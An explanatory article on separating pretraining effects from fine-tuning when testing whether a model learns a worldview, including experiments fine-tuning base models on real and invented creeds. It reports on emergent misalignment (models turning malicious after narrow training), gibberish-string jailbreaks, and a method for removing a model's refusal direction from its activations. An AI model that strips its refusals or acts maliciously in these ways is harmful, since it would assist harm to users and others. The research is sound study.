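# Controlling for pretraining leakage when testing whether a fine-tuned language model has learned a worldview

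## What is pretraining leakage, and why does it confuse tests of learning?

Pretraining leakage can lead researchers to credit fine-tuning data for behaviour that depends partly or entirely on what a language model learned in pretraining. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a model on a small set of opinions, find that it now behaves as though it held the whole worldview behind them, and wrongly conclude that the worldview came from the new data alone.

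A language model is a program that predicts text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but hasn't been trained as an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model has to learn a lot to predict well. For example, it needs the rules of chess to continue a chess game, and has to model Barack Obama to some extent to continue one of his speeches. They use the word "persona" for a character that the model can write as, with that character's typical opinions and manner.

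Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to turn base models into assistants, and researchers use it to give a model a new trait and see what else changes. The training examples are often written by another language model, called the teacher model. Some developers add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model trains on more documents. When those documents are machine-written and present a chosen claim as true, researchers call the training synthetic document fine-tuning.

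A prompt, the text that a user gives a model, can change the model's behaviour a great deal without changing any of its parameters. A few-shot prompt contains several examples of the wanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an early case from 2021, in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's request, and a model with no assistant training responded in the assistant's role. Experimenters can use this effect as a comparison, called the few-shot baseline. They put a few of the training examples in the model's prompt instead of training on them, and see how much of the wanted behaviour the prompt produces by itself.

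Tests of opinion and conduct produce thousands of free-form answers, so researchers usually score them with an LLM judge, a second language model given a scoring rubric. This scoring can be unreliable. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored one fixed set of answers under different judges and cut-off rules, and the share counted as misaligned (roughly, harmful or hostile) ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

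### What learning a worldview would mean

A worldview is a connected set of factual, moral and metaphysical claims from which further judgements and actions follow. A model has therefore learned a worldview only if it reaches the right verdict on cases that no training example mentions, and acts on that verdict. 
Repeating or paraphrasing its training sentences is not enough.

Suppose an invented religion teaches that rivers are persons and that damming a river enslaves it. We fine-tune a model on a few thousand answers that affirm these doctrines, and none of the answers mentions investment. A user then asks the model to write a brochure for a hydroelectric fund, and the model declines, saying that the fund profits from slavery.

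The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) makes the same distinction in *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, using murder as the example. If the training data show an assistant refusing to help with murder, refusing reworded requests takes only fairly shallow generalisation. A model that refuses after training on data that only affirm that murder is wrong has generalised from an assertion to an action. 1a3orn ran this kind of test with Catholicism and an invented religion, Gramenism.

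### Three explanations for one score

The declined brochure has at least three possible explanations, which the rest of the discussion calls demonstration, selection and derivation.

Demonstration means that the fine-tuning data contained the behaviour after all. For example, the teacher model's answers may have included a few refusals close enough to the test question that the fine-tuned model could answer it by copying them and changing the nouns.

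Under selection, pretraining had already supplied a suitable persona, and the fine-tuning data only selected it. Internet text includes many devout people who decline to help with what their faith forbids. Marks and colleagues describe the mechanism by asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give output y in response to input x. Training on the example then makes the assistant more like that character, including in its other habits. This is how they explain emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, goes on to give malicious answers about unrelated matters.

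Derivation is the explanation most people have in mind when they say a model has learned a worldview. The model learned claims that were new to it (rivers are persons, dams enslave them), and the refusal follows from those claims and what it already knew about hydroelectric funds.

Suppose an LLM judge reads the answers to 100 such requests and counts 60 refusals. That score fits three explanations equally well. The model may have copied the refusals, adopted a pious persona that refuses anything that might conflict with its faith, or inferred its answers from doctrine, succeeding in 60 cases and failing in 40.

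This difficulty arises in published work. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training data included no demonstrations of answering in German, yet the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. This rules out demonstration and looks like derivation, since a newly learned claim led to an action. Marks and colleagues instead count it as evidence for persona selection, because they view a statement about a character as another way of telling the model who the character is. Both readings seem fair, because Pangolin was new to the model but the pretraining corpus already included fiction in which characters fit their descriptions.

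Gupta and colleagues point out that the same surface behaviour can come from different processes, including role-play, following ambiguous instructions, and a genuine internal goal. Many groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, but it is still unclear which process produces it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists rival explanations based on a latent persona, the intent implied by the data, or the training process itself. The evidence for each comes from a different mix of models and datasets, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. In related theoretical work, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes teaching a model something from eliciting what it could already do. Selection is close to elicitation, while derivation needs at least some teaching.

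### What leaks, and how it differs from contamination

Pretraining leakage is behaviour that researchers attribute to fine-tuning but that depends on what the model learned in pretraining. There are several kinds, and a fix for one may not fix the others.

The content of a worldview can leak from pretraining. Catholicism's prohibitions are widely known, and 1a3orn presumes that pretraining data contain thousands of examples of Catholics refusing to do things on principle. A model fine-tuned on warm answers about baptism therefore doesn't need to derive a view of contraception, because it can associate those answers with Catholicism and draw on what it learned in pretraining.

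A persona can also leak. 1a3orn worried mainly about this and therefore avoided murder and bomb-making as test topics. The internet now holds many transcripts of chatbot conversations, with their stock phrases, denials of having feelings, and refusals to help make a bomb. A model pretrained on those transcripts has already learned a chatbot persona, and fine-tuning it to answer questions can bring that persona out, including its refusals, even if the fine-tuning data contain no refusals. This is also why some models from other companies claim that OpenAI trained them. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models, which have had no chatbot training, can also refuse requests.

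Inventing the river religion prevents leakage of content, because no text about it exists, but it doesn't prevent leakage of form, which is harder to see. Plenty of pretraining text shows that religions usually have sacred things, taboos, and believers who dislike mockery. If a user asks for a pamphlet ridiculing the river religion and the model declines, fine-tuning may have contributed to the refusal only by teaching the model that this is a religion.

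Pretraining leakage is easy to confuse with benchmark contamination, which is a different problem. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and it is contaminated when those questions or their answers occur in the training data, so that a model can score well from memory. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out for their own benchmark, because they tested publicly released models whose pretraining they did not control. Researchers can reduce contamination by writing new questions just before the test. New questions do not prevent leakage, because a model can still answer a new question about contraception using what it learned in pretraining about Catholic views on the subject.

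### The before-and-after measure

The usual first step is to run the same test on the model before fine-tuning and subtract. If r is the rate of the behaviour, the share of answers that show it, then

gain = r(after) − r(before).

Subtraction removes whatever the model was already doing, which is clearly better than reporting the later rate alone. Gains are hard to compare when the starting rates differ, though, because a behaviour that begins at 60% can rise by at most 40 points. Domingues and colleagues met this with deception, which their models already showed in 46% to 70% of answers before any of the new training. Their benchmark therefore divides the gain by the headroom:

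Δ = (r(after) − r(before)) / (1 − r(before)).

A rise from 10% to 55% and a rise from 60% to 80% both give Δ = 0.5, since each uses up half of the room that was left. (Their "before" model has already had training as an assistant, although they call it the base model. Subtracting its rate takes out the visible effects of that training along with those of pretraining.)

Neither version can separate demonstration from selection or derivation, because leakage concerns what the model was able to do before fine-tuning, and the subtraction removes only what it did. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. But when they skipped the fine-tuning and put an instruction to accept such requests before the conversation, the model accepted 76.1% of them. A starting rate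 of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model was incapable of a behaviour. The result does not mean that three quarters of the gain was illusory, since obeying an explicit instruction is different from having a standing tendency.

A matched control, a model trained in the same way on data that differ only in the feature under test, further narrows down the possible causes of a shift. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these controls hardly shifted. This is good evidence that the content of the answers caused the shift, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. But it doesn't distinguish between demonstration, selection and derivation, because the answers would cause the shift under all three.

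### A two-by-two example

A more ambitious design is meant to measure leakage by comparing results for a real worldview with results for an invented one. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on 5,000 answers affirming a real creed and another copy on 5,000 answers affirming the river religion, with no moral refusals in either dataset. Each copy is then given requests that its own creed forbids, and the original model, without fine-tuning, is given both lists. The figures below are made-up refusal rates.

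| | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real creed | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Invented creed | 5% | 50% | 45 points |

The gains differ by 60 − 45 = 15 points. The table does not establish that these 15 points came from leaked knowledge of the real creed, or that the other 45 were learned during fine-tuning.

Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences. In its standard form, one group receives a treatment and another does not, and the analyst assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. This assumption holds for language models because a model's parameters don't change without training. Apart from sampling noise and judge error, 60 and 45 are therefore each fair estimates of how much fine-tuning changed the answers on one list of questions.

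The difference between the two gains is hard to interpret here because both groups get the treatment. *Factorial Difference-in-Differences* (Xu, Zhao and Ding, 2024) analyses designs like this, such as a study of whether Catholicism slowed growth in French departments that all went through the Second Industrial Revolution. It shows that the difference in gains establishes that the treatment had a larger effect in one group, but not that the factor dividing the groups caused the larger effect. That conclusion requires a further assumption, which here is that the river religion's gain would have matched the real creed's if the river religion had also been in the pretraining data.

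That conclusion is justified only if the two tests are otherwise equal. The datasets need the same size and variety, and a teacher model working from a two-page description of an invented religion may well write less detailed answers than one drawing on centuries of theology. The doctrines must settle the test cases equally clearly, and the judge must recognize a river-worshipper's refusal as reliably as a Catholic's. The model may also learn the two religions at different speeds. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports, for a set of medical terms and their codes, that fine-tuning worked best on facts the model had partly learned in pretraining and less well on facts almost absent from it. If the same is true of religious doctrines, part of the 15 points comes from slower learning, and more training on the river religion might remove it.

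The choice of scale can reverse the result. The real creed gained more both in points and as a share of headroom (0.75 against 0.47), but its refusal rate rose fourfold while the invented creed's rose tenfold. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, warn that difference-in-differences estimates usually depend on the scale, and that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one. An experimenter can at least choose the scale in advance and publish all four rates.

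If each rate is based on 40 independent questions, the whole 15-point difference could also easily be noise, because its standard error is about 12 points. With 400 questions per rate, roughly what Domingues and colleagues use for each behaviour, the standard error falls to about 4 points.

Even if all of this is in order and the 15-point difference is real, it would measure only the leakage of content. A persona of the devout believer learned in pretraining, or a general expectation that religions have taboos, would raise the refusal rate for both creeds. Any equal increase would cancel out in the subtraction, but the invented creed's 45 points would still include it.

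## What do models already do before any fine-tuning?

Researchers can look for behaviour learned in pretraining by asking a base model the test questions. They have done this for refusal, the behaviour in the hydroelectric example.

### Refusals from models with no chat training

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda tested whether models refuse harmful instructions before any fine-tuning. In 2024 many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, because pretraining merely teaches them to continue internet text. Kissane and his colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models and to a chat model built from each. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, where "B" stands for billion parameters.

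Base models continue documents, so the experimenters had to make each request look like the start of a conversation. Qwen's base model worked with its chat version's format. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so they adjusted its format and labelled the reply as coming from an "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they used a plain transcript with one label for the user and one for the assistant. They left out the opening sentence that its chat version normally gets, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, to avoid telling the base model how to behave. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and also checked answers by hand.

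On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, while the chat models refused 90% and 3%. The base models were already distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, since a model that apologized regardless of the request would have refused both kinds about equally often.

More recent figures are similar or lower. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models with no training beyond pretraining refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries.

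### Moving a refusal direction between models

A base model and a chat model could refuse for unrelated reasons, so Kissane and colleagues also examined the models' activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces, one list for every token (a word or piece of a word), as a model processes text. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and others had already found that one direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses.

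To find the direction, the experimenters average the activations over harmful instructions, average them again over harmless ones, and subtract. Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of instructions, and computed one direction from each base model and another from its chat version. They then intervened on the base model in two ways. They could add a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer, which should cause refusals. Or they could remove the direction at every layer and token, replacing each activation vector c with

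c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The subtraction leaves everything in c except its component along r̂.

In Qwen and Gemma, adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, but also made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction eliminated most of the refusals the base models produced without intervention. I think the removal result is better evidence, because a strong enough push on the activations might force a refusal through a route the base model doesn't normally use. Removal showed that the base models' existing refusals depended on the same direction as the chat models' refusals. For these two models, chat training appears to have strengthened a mechanism they had already learned in pretraining.

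*SafeEvo* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It extracted small circuits, each with less than 1% of a model's parameters, that refused every harmful query in a test set unlike the one used to find them. When the circuit was removed, the rest of the model refused none of them.

### LLaMA 1 and the text from before ChatGPT

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their base models may have learned refusals from chatbot transcripts. LLaMA 1 is a natural comparison because all its web data predate ChatGPT.

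LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot transcripts can't be the only source of refusals. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas those from Qwen and Gemma often sounded like a chat model's. Vicuna, the chat model built from LLaMA 1, gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues added LLaMA 1's own refusal direction to its activations, it often produced what they call an "incompetent refusal", a claim that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out.

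The removal experiment also failed in the LLaMA 1 base model, where taking out the refusal direction barely changed how often the model refused. In Vicuna, removal worked with the direction computed from Vicuna but not with the one computed from the base model. This suggests that chat training gave Vicuna a way of refusing that LLaMA 1 lacked, even though LLaMA 1 refused about as often as the other base models.

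The comparison can't establish that ChatGPT text accounts for the whole difference. LLaMA 1 is an older and weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, and developers changed much else about pretraining in the following years. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A cleaner test would pretrain two models on corpora that differ only in whether they contain chatbot text, and researchers have begun to run experiments that alter the corpus.

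### Were these really base models?

The first reader to comment on the post doubted that these were ordinary base models and suspected that their developers had added some safety training before release. Other commenters found partial support for this in the developers' reports. Alibaba reported that the pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included text written by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content. Another reader replied that a model trained on such data is still learning to predict the next word. This is true, but the first reader's concern was the source of the text, and a corpus that includes instruction data already contains examples of some behaviour we usually attribute to fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues added this point to their limitations.

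The sceptic had proposed testing Pythia, a model whose pretraining corpus is public. One of the experimenters ran Pythia 12B, which refused 13% of harmful requests. The sceptic replied that this "changes my mind somewhat", but was puzzled because they had found no examples of such refusals in the corpus. A commenter who had suggested that filtering explained the refusals withdrew the idea because it didn't fit LLaMA 1. The best guess in the thread was that people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how, which would explain why older base models so often generate refusals of this kind.

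Another objection is that assistants in real life and fiction often decline to do terrible things, so a model that predicts text well should sometimes follow the "assistant" label in the prompt with a refusal. One commenter said a base model would presumably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". I find this persuasive, though it is a prediction, not a measurement. If it is right, the refusal rate reflects a character evoked by a single word in the prompt.

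A model's refusal rate before fine-tuning can depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with the bare transcript and 100% with Vicuna's opening sentence about a helpful and polite assistant, though many of those refusals were incompetent. If a fine-tuned version then refused 95%, we could report a gain of 82 points or a loss of 5, depending on which prompt we had used for the "before" measurement. Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact rates.

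The same result shows a weakness in counting refusals by their opening words. "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that" and "I'm sorry, that would be wrong" both count, but only the second resembles a moral refusal. An experimenter testing the river religion would want to count these separately, because a base model's reply that it doesn't know how to write a brochure is not evidence of religious belief.

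### How early do personas form?

A worldview involves a character with many behaviours, not only refusal. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal traces of four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They examined 17 of the published checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining.

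A persona vector is much like a refusal direction. The experimenters had the model write text that shows a trait and text that shows its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to be evil, so the experimenters described a character instead. For example, they told the model that Alex intends to cause harm, then asked what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They used twenty situations with five descriptions each, which gave 100 answers per trait. An LLM judge scored every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenters kept only those that passed on both. They then tested each vector by adding it to the model's activations on a separate set of neutral prompts and measuring how much the trait score rose.

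Working persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method can't find them until the model writes coherent sentences. The evil trait, which is common online and fairly simple to imitate, reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The experimenters next added vectors from the early checkpoints to the finished chat model, which had gone through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. The early vectors still steered the model, although those from the earliest usable checkpoint had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). Post-training did change how strongly the traits responded to steering. Most of the suppression of evil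 and sycophancy came during direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The experiment by Moskvoretskii and colleagues supports the claim that post-training leaves these directions in place and that the chat model still responds to them. Their conclusion that post-training draws out personas instead of installing them is broader, and the experiment doesn't show that everything the chat model does depends on these directions. The effects were also fairly modest. In one comparison, adding the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 on a 100-point scale. A replication on a second model, Apertus-8B, mostly agreed, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. Any large corpus also contains many examples of all four traits, so the result makes it likely that a general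 "devout believer" is available early in pretraining but is little evidence about a particular set of doctrines.

Emotion follows the same pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read emotional content from a model's activations, and the probes did equally well on base models and their instruction-tuned versions. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's answers depend on it.

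### A worldview that appeared after pretraining

The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining supplied, but a survey of models' beliefs about the world suggests otherwise. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight chat models an 18-item psychological questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing (worth exploring) and alive (animate and intentional). On average, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales.

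To find out where this bleakness came from, they compared the base and chat versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The base model scored within the human range on good, safe and alive, and just below it on enticing. The chat version scored about the same on enticing but significantly lower on the other three, which put it below the human range on those as well. So the departure from human norms appeared after pretraining, at least in this model family. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to anticipate harm in users' requests may lead it to describe the world as less safe. They add that they can't tell from a single pair of models which part of post-training was responsible.

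Random answering could explain part of the result. Each item is scored from 0 to 5, so a model that picked answers at random would average 2.5 on every scale. The human averages are 2.88 for safe and 3.01 for alive, and if we take the human range as one standard deviation either side, 2.5 falls inside both. It misses the range for good by about a tenth of a point. Random answers would therefore look fairly human on three scales and too low on enticing, roughly as the base model's did. The base model's answers also varied more between runs, so the experimenters gave it twenty runs instead of ten. I doubt that noise explains everything, but the base model may look human partly because it has no consistent outlook.

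The survey also matters for choosing a baseline, because most experiments on opinions fine-tune a chat model that already has views. On a second questionnaire, with 119 possible positions on subjects such as free will and the purpose of life, the eight chat models all agreed on 53. If two laboratories fine-tuned two of these models on different creeds and found that both models considered society unjust, the agreement might not have come from either dataset. Prompting can also change the answers substantially. Without any training, a 171-word statement of contemplative principles in the prompt shifted the models' answers on more than half of the positions.

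### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose the persona selection model to explain most of these findings together. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, including many candidates for the character called the Assistant, and that each post-training example shifts weight towards the candidates that would have given that answer. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further. On this view, we can predict much of an AI assistant's behaviour by asking what the Assistant character would do.

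In its strictest form this is Bayes' rule. If h is a candidate persona and the training example is answer y to input x, then

new weight of h ∝ old weight of h × P(y | x, h).

Suppose a model gives a devout persona 1% of the weight and an ordinary assistant 99%, and the devout persona is three times as likely as the assistant to produce each training answer. After ten answers, the odds in favour of the devout persona rise from 1:99 to about 600:1 (3¹⁰ / 99). Tests would find almost no pious behaviour before fine-tuning and almost nothing but pious behaviour afterwards, although the model had learned nothing new about religion. But a persona that starts with zero weight stays at zero however many examples the model sees, so it matters whether a worldview was in the pretraining data.

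Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong. They allow that post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax an assistant uses to call software tools. They also don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that models always stay in character, or that the persona accounts for all of an assistant's behaviour.

The plainest evidence against this theory would be an assistant behaving in ways extremely unlike any human, fictional character or other persona in the corpus. Possible examples include models claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradicting themselves within a few lines over whether 3 + 5 = 8, and complying with harmful requests after reading strings of gibberish. Marks and colleagues explain all of these as failures to portray a persona accurately, like an author who writes a brilliant physicist but gets the physics wrong. Each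 explanation is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute if it can explain any strange behaviour this way.

The theory would also be weaker if the Assistant used internal representations unrelated to those for other characters, but the evidence on this point mostly supports it. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training moves models towards one region of persona space but only loosely tethers them to it, and Marks and colleagues note that the same axis already exists in the base models. Post-trained models have some features that their base models lack (under 1% in one study), and these often concern refusal or questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues warn that the reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret than the new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

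Marks and colleagues' most awkward result comes from a prompt in which a user offers two tasks, a harmless probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water, and says a coin flip will decide between them. The text stops just as the coin lands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave each side about even odds. Because the text is the user's message, a model that was only playing the Assistant would have no reason to favour either side. One explanation the researchers offer is that the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the model writes. They count the result as evidence against the extreme view that post-trained models are pure predictors of text, but don't think it does much to settle how far personas explain an assistant's behaviour.

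A reader of their post asked whether the theory will still hold once developers spend more computation on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. The authors expect more post-training to allow more behaviour that no persona explains, but they had not found the theory less useful as a guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### What a base-model score can establish

If a base model already shows a behaviour, seeing it after fine-tuning isn't enough to show that the new data taught it. Anyone with access to the base model can easily check for this. The test is most informative when the experimenter uses the exact questions planned for the fine-tuned model, tries several prompts, reads the model's reasons as well as counting its refusals, and picks a model whose pretraining corpus is public. A few-shot baseline may reveal behaviour that the other prompts miss.

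A base model's score can't show that fine-tuning taught nothing. The base versions of Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA 1 all refused some harmful requests, and the chat versions all refused more. Chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in two of the models and added a different one in the third, but no one could tell from the refusal rates alone which had happened in each model.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model when to use a behaviour it already has. For example, a base model may be able to portray a believer declining to take part in something sinful. But if its pretraining data didn't include the doctrine that dams enslave rivers, it still has to learn that such a believer would decline to help with a hydroelectric brochure.

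## Can a model learn to act on a religion that was invented for the test?

1a3orn tested this on small base models in September 2025. They trained a model to affirm a creed's moral teaching, kept every moral refusal out of the training data, and then asked the model for help with things the creed forbids. They used Catholicism first and then Gramenism, a religion about grass that they made up.

### Why the test avoids murder and bombs

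1a3orn avoided these topics because of the chatbot persona that models pick up in pretraining. They had noticed that even a version of DeepSeek's R1 with no ethics training was fairly ready to refuse such requests, so they looked for moral views that an ordinary chatbot doesn't hold. Most chatbots will list arguments for contraception, so a model that refuses probably isn't falling back on that persona.

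Starting from a base model removes another confound. A chat model has already been trained to refuse some requests, and it may extend those refusals to new topics. Outsiders usually can't inspect the examples used in that training.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses arbitrary preferences for much the same reason. The experiment was meant to measure how well a model had learned a set of rules, one of which was to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The model already partly followed the rules about honesty and avoiding harm, so the effects of training on those rules were harder to see.

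### The training data

1a3orn combined three datasets. They wrote the prompts by hand and had a DeepSeek chat model, the teacher, write the answers.

The ordinary questions covered subjects such as mathematics, geography and history. They taught the base model to answer users as a chatbot does, and none of the answers was a refusal.

The teacher had instructions to answer the creed questions as a Catholic. Some questions were directly about morals, such as whether abortion is always wrong. Others were about why God created the world, how a just God can send anyone to hell, or which thirteenth-century thinker is underrated. The answers often stated Catholic claims as fact, without attributing them to the Church, so they trained the model to speak as a believer. Again, none of the answers was a refusal.

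The third dataset contained only refusals made for reasons unrelated to morality. The assistant declined because the input was gibberish, it had no access to current information, or the question made no sense (one user asked for the capital of Venus). The teacher kept trying to answer even very confused questions, so 1a3orn gave it a list of possible reasons for refusing, and the resulting refusals were rather formulaic. 1a3orn read about 320 of them to check that none mentioned right and wrong or harm.

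### The Catholic model

1a3orn fine-tuned a Mistral base model with 12 billion parameters on 6,000 examples: 45% ordinary questions, 45% Catholic questions and 10% non-moral refusals. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then wrote about 40 requests that a strict Catholic would turn down, and used an LLM to label each answer as an acceptance, a refusal or a deflection.

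The model refused 80% of the requests. When asked for arguments that abortion is good, it said that complying would mean advocating a morally evil act, contrary to Catholic teaching and natural law. When asked for three ways contraception had improved the world, it replied that contraception had not improved the world.

A model that refused everything would also score well on this test, so 1a3orn tried 40 requests meant to have nothing to do with Catholicism. The model refused 8% of them, or about three. One asked for reasons why common arguments against Communism are false. That refusal was reasonable, because the Church has condemned Communism, which 1a3orn had forgotten when writing the request. The model also refused to help a user persuade a friend to give up online role-playing games, on the grounds that this would be manipulative, and suggested prayer, charity or wholesome hobbies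 instead.

In the Communism answer, the model called itself a "Catholic AI", a phrase that appears nowhere in the training data. In that data, the assistant mostly referred to itself as an AI in the non-moral refusals and spoke as a Catholic in the creed answers, so the model apparently combined the two.

### Why the non-moral refusals mattered

1a3orn then left out the non-moral refusals and trained the same base model on 6,000 examples, split evenly between ordinary and Catholic questions. This model refused only about 17% of the objectionable requests and deflected or half-answered another 17%. It was trained on slightly more Catholic examples than the previous model (3,000 against 2,700), so a lack of Catholic material can't explain the drop in refusals.

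Some answers that the judge marked as acceptances were still quite Catholic. When a user asked for three reasons why abortion is good, the model replied that it isn't, listed reasons that pro-choice advocates might give, and then condemned abortion again. Counting such answers as acceptances is a common convention. The judging instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also treat an answer as compliance if it expresses concern but still supplies what the user wanted. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) divides the same range more finely, into direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. On that kind of scale, the Catholic model without refusal examples might appear to follow its creed more closely than the 17% suggests, although it would still refuse far less often.

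1a3orn calls the non-moral refusals a "bridge" and explains their effect by the kind of character the model learns to play. Most people push back when a question makes no sense, so someone who tries to answer every scrap of text is abnormally compliant. A model that has learned to play such a person is unlikely to play them as morally stubborn. A few refusals of gibberish make the character more human, and the model then raises moral objections more readily.

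A more mundane explanation is that the bridge taught the model a template for refusing. The non-moral refusals often say that the assistant can't comply because the command would require something it can't do. Many of the moral refusals open the same way and then add a Catholic reason. One could separate the two explanations by replacing the refusals with examples in which the assistant pushes back without refusing, for instance by correcting a false premise. Those examples should also help if character is what matters, but they should help much less if the model mainly needed a template.

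There may also be a reason inside the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked OLMo-3 through its published checkpoints. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text settled during pretraining, with their cosine similarity to the fully trained versions rising from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. But the base model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's, which is above chance but far from a match. OLMo-3 therefore finished pretraining with a good representation of moral content but little of the mechanism its chat version would use to refuse requests.

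If Mistral's base model is similar, the creed questions gave it opinions to apply and the bridge helped it build a way of declining. This is a guess. Reblitz-Richardson tested what causes refusals in only one model, and found that its refusals depended mainly on whether a request looked harmful and much less on other moral content. The Qwen and Gemma base models discussed earlier already had refusal directions that worked like those in their chat versions, so the need for a bridge may vary between model families.

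Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) later found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that combining demonstrations of the wanted behaviour with documents explaining a set of values had much more effect than using either alone.

### A religion about grass

The Catholic result can't show that the model derived its refusals from the creed answers, because it could have learned the Church's prohibitions in pretraining. A reader of the post suggested a version of the selection explanation, in which the model had combined an assistant persona, a Catholic persona and a persona that sometimes refuses. Models can adopt a ready-made character with very little direction. In *What am I, if not an AI?*, a Mistral chat model trained to stop calling itself an AI began calling itself Maria.

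1a3orn therefore invented Gramenism, a religion that no one in the pretraining data could have followed. It is named after the Latin word for grass. Its God, Grameus, is the Eternal Blade, with a threefold nature of Root, Blade and Seed. Evil enters the world through *monocultura*, which breaks the commandment of "Unity in Diversity" and weakens hearts, homes and societies as well as fields. Gramenists never eat single-grain bread or drink single-grain alcohol, and they avoid habitually eating alone. They believe a lawn should look like a prairie, with many species growing together.

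The creed follows the outline of familiar religions, which limits how much of it was new to the fine-tuned model, but the model had to learn the doctrines and taboos from the fine-tuning data. 1a3orn wrote several short catechisms with the help of language models, then about 2,000 prompts, and had DeepSeek answer as a Gramenist. They varied the catechisms' wording, the kinds of question and the believers' personalities so that the fine-tuned model would learn the doctrine rather than particular sentences. Some prompts were hostile. When a user called the religion dumb, DeepSeek defended it at length, but it never refused to answer.

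The mixture was again 45% ordinary questions, 45% Gramenist questions and 10% non-moral refusals, but with about 12,000 examples in total. The Gramenist share comes to more than 5,000 answers, so most prompts must have received more than one answer. 1a3orn thought about five times as much data would have been ideal.

The trained model refused about 60% of requests that went against Gramenist principles. It wouldn't explain how to plant a monoculture lawn, and it turned down a request for a pamphlet on why Gramenism is dumb, citing the "moral law" of holy diversity.

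| Run | Examples | Ordinary / creed / non-moral refusals | Refused objectionable requests | Refused unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 6,000 | 45 / 45 / 10 | 80% | 8% |
| Catholic, no refusal examples | 6,000 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 17%, plus 17% deflected | not reported |
| Gramenist | about 12,000 | 45 / 45 / 10 | about 60% | "without excessive refusals", no figure |

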